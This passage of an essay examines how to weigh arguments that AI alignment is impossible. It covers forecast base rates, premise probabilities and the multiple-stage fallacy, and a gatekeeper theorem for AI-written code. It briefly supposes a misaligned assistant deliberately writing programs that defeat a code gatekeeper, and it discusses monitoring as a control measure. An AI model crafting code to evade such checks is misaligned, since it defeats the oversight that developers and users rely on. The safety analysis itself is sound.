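These examples can't show how often impossibility arguments fail, because nobody chose them systematically. A comment in *Futurism's Track Record* recommends doing so. A list of blunders leaves out cases where the skeptics were right, such as one that Newcomb mentions. Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who correctly called this absurd.

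Some researchers have scored whole batches of forecasts instead. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions he examined had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, and expertise made little difference. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) describes a panel that judged all 100 innovations forecast in a 1967 book and rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The same method can be used on impossibility arguments, but these rates don't carry over because such arguments are a different sort of claim.

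*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) documents its method in detail. The organisation that commissioned the study chose 17 documents. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of them and found 761 clear and complete enough to assess. Researchers then looked up what had happened, and a senior analyst reviewed their findings. The researchers could verify only 435 forecasts, which might bias the results if accurate forecasts are easier to check.

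A similar study of impossibility arguments could go like this:

1. Choose the sources before looking at outcomes, for example every issue of three science magazines from 1880 to 1930.
2. Extract every argument that something can't be done, leave out forecasts and judgements of cost, and count repetitions of an argument once.
3. Record each claim and its premises before anyone looks up what happened.
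4. Have different people establish the outcome, and how hard anyone had tried to bring it about.

The last step matters because many of the arguments will not have failed so far. If 30 out of 200 had failed by now, the failure rate so far would be 15 per cent. But the other 170 may never have been tested, and some of them might fail later.

### How much support a flawless proof gives

Without a base rate, we can still estimate how likely an argument's premises are to be true. Suppose a proof contains no mistakes, but getting from its theorem to "alignment is impossible" requires five independent premises, each 90 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

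The answer changes if the premises depend on each other or if there is a second argument for the same conclusion.

| Situation | Chance that at least one argument is sound |
|---|---|
| Five independent premises | 59% |
| Five premises that are all true or all false together | 90% |
| Five premises of which no two are ever false together | 50% |
| The first premise is 90% likely, and each later one 97% likely if the earlier ones are true | 80% |
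| Two independent arguments like the first | 83% |
| Two such arguments that share one premise | 79% |

If several arguments depend on the same premise, and that premise is 90 per cent likely, together they can't give more than 90 per cent support. Shared premises are common in alignment. Arguments from Turing's, Rice's and Gödel's theorems tend to assume that developers need a method that works for every system, so they are usually not three separate reasons for pessimism.

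The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how to guard against a false premise. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. In case they didn't evaporate, the physicists also argued that cosmic rays would make such black holes too, and that any dangerous kind would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

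An argument's support isn't quite the same as the probability of its conclusion, because the conclusion can be true even if the argument is bad. Ord and colleagues give the general formula. Here, if *q* is the chance that alignment is impossible when the argument is unsound, the total chance that it is impossible is 0.59 + 0.41*q*, or about 80 per cent when *q* is 50 per cent.

Ord and colleagues also distinguish errors of calculation from errors in the model and in the underlying theory. Checking a proof in Lean makes errors of calculation very unlikely, but it can't show that the theorem describes real AI systems.

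Multiplying probabilities can mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee, and gave him a 2 per cent chance, about the same as winning six coin tosses in a row. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* reproduces a passage in which he explains that we should estimate the probability of each stage on the assumption that all the earlier stages went through. For example, a candidate who has won the early contests is stronger than he looked in August.

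Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who refuse to give any stage a high probability can make anything look unlikely. Mathematicians have checked Wantzel's proof for almost two centuries, so each step deserves a probability far above 90 per cent. A critic who divided the proof into 20 steps and gave each 90 per cent would conclude that the theorem has only a 12 per cent chance of being true. The calculation is worth doing only for premises that are in doubt.

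### Questions for an alignment researcher

A researcher who meets a new proof that alignment is impossible could ask these questions in order:

1. What exactly does it rule out: a perfect guarantee, a general method, or every safe system?
2. Would the same reasoning rule out something that already exists?
3. Which real methods does the model leave out, and can developers make any of its premises false?
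4. If it is a worst-case result, how often do hard cases come up, and could someone produce them on purpose?
5. Is what remains possible good enough?
6. How likely are the remaining premises to be true together, and does an independent argument reach the same conclusion?

The first two questions come first because readers can ask them without following the proof. For example, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) concludes that training an AI to follow a complex set of written principles would be catastrophic because it requires universal approximation, the ability to get as close as one likes to any continuous function. Polynomials also have that ability, and computers safely use them to calculate sines and logarithms. Universal approximation therefore can't be dangerous by itself, and the argument needs another premise about AI.

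*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) offers a better argument to try the questions on. In its setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. A program is safe if it never performs a particular forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle proves that if every approval must rest on evidence that a machine can check, no rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. A rulebook that could do so could also certify every program that never halts, which Turing's theorem rules out.

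So the theorem rules out a complete rulebook, but not safe programs or useful gatekeepers, and Pérez-Acle says so. It is also consistent with systems that already exist. Linux has a gatekeeper for programs that users add to the core of the operating system, and it rejects some safe programs, as the theorem implies it must.

The model gives programs unlimited time. If developers limit programs to a million steps, the gatekeeper can always reach the right answer by simulating that many steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than simulation on every program, so the check may take a lot of computing time. The model also leaves out monitors, which let any program run and block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it.

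Hard cases were rare in a test on 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on their length, but running each for 128 steps missed none. For a different rule, that a program's output must not depend on a secret, even the longest test wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of the harmless programs. However, when Pérez-Acle generated programs designed to defeat a particular gatekeeper, the programs succeeded every time unless the gatekeeper simulated them for the whole time limit. A misaligned assistant might write such programs deliberately, so their rarity among random programs is only slightly reassuring.

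A checkable list could still include every program the assistant needs and exclude every unsafe one. In tests on very small model systems, a crude rule that approved only systems with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 72 per cent of the safe systems with three states and 47 per cent of those with five. Such a rule might exclude very little that an assistant needs if it only edits spreadsheets, but could exclude a lot if it writes all kinds of software.

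The theorem itself is about as certain as Turing's. It implies that nobody can safely run programs written by AI only if the programs have no time limit, nothing monitors them, and the gatekeeper must approve every safe one. Developers can choose to make these premises false, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability of 90 per cent and multiply.

### Arguments that AI cannot be dangerous

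The same questions apply to reassuring arguments. Some people say that AI can't be dangerous because it doesn't understand or want anything. The same reasoning would imply that the smallpox virus was harmless, but it killed hundreds of millions of people. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines will never rule the world because AGI is impossible. Even if they are right about AGI, their conclusion also depends on the premise that only a machine with human-like general intelligence could take control from people.

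Ord and colleagues point out that a report calling a disaster impossible shows only that it is impossible if the report's argument is sound. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI disaster at 5 per cent, then hears an argument that it can't happen, with five independent premises that are each 90 per cent likely to be true. The chance that at least one premise is false is about 41 per cent. If the chance of disaster stays at 5 per cent when the argument is unsound, the new estimate is 0.41 × 5 per cent, or about 2 per cent, which is still far from zero.

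Experts working on dangerous things sometimes leave out premises that matter. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, mostly because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

### The cost of being wrong

The worse an outcome would be, the less evidence it takes to justify guarding against it, though its severity doesn't make it more likely. If a precaution costs *c* and would certainly prevent a loss *L*, it is worth taking on average when the probability of the loss is above *c*/*L*. For a precaution that costs $1 billion and a loss of $1 trillion, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. If the loss is ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent.

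*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this principle to AI, which it compares with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and the paper argues that rough estimates have to do when a choice can't wait. An obvious objection is that this would let anyone get anything banned by describing a big enough catastrophe. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI, but Ord and colleagues have a more general one. We have no more reason to expect disaster from dropping a pencil, for example, than from not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out.

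In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that a safety claim should require more evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure would be, and that researchers should scrutinise every such claim as though it were false. This is a sensible rule for testing claims and deciding whether to rely on them, but it would be a bad rule for forming beliefs, because a safety claim about a dangerous system can still be true.

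The same belief can also support opposite decisions. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that alignment is impossible. That leaves a 40 per cent chance that it is possible, which is enough to justify more research given how valuable success would be, but the same estimate is an overwhelming reason not to switch on a superintelligence in the meantime.
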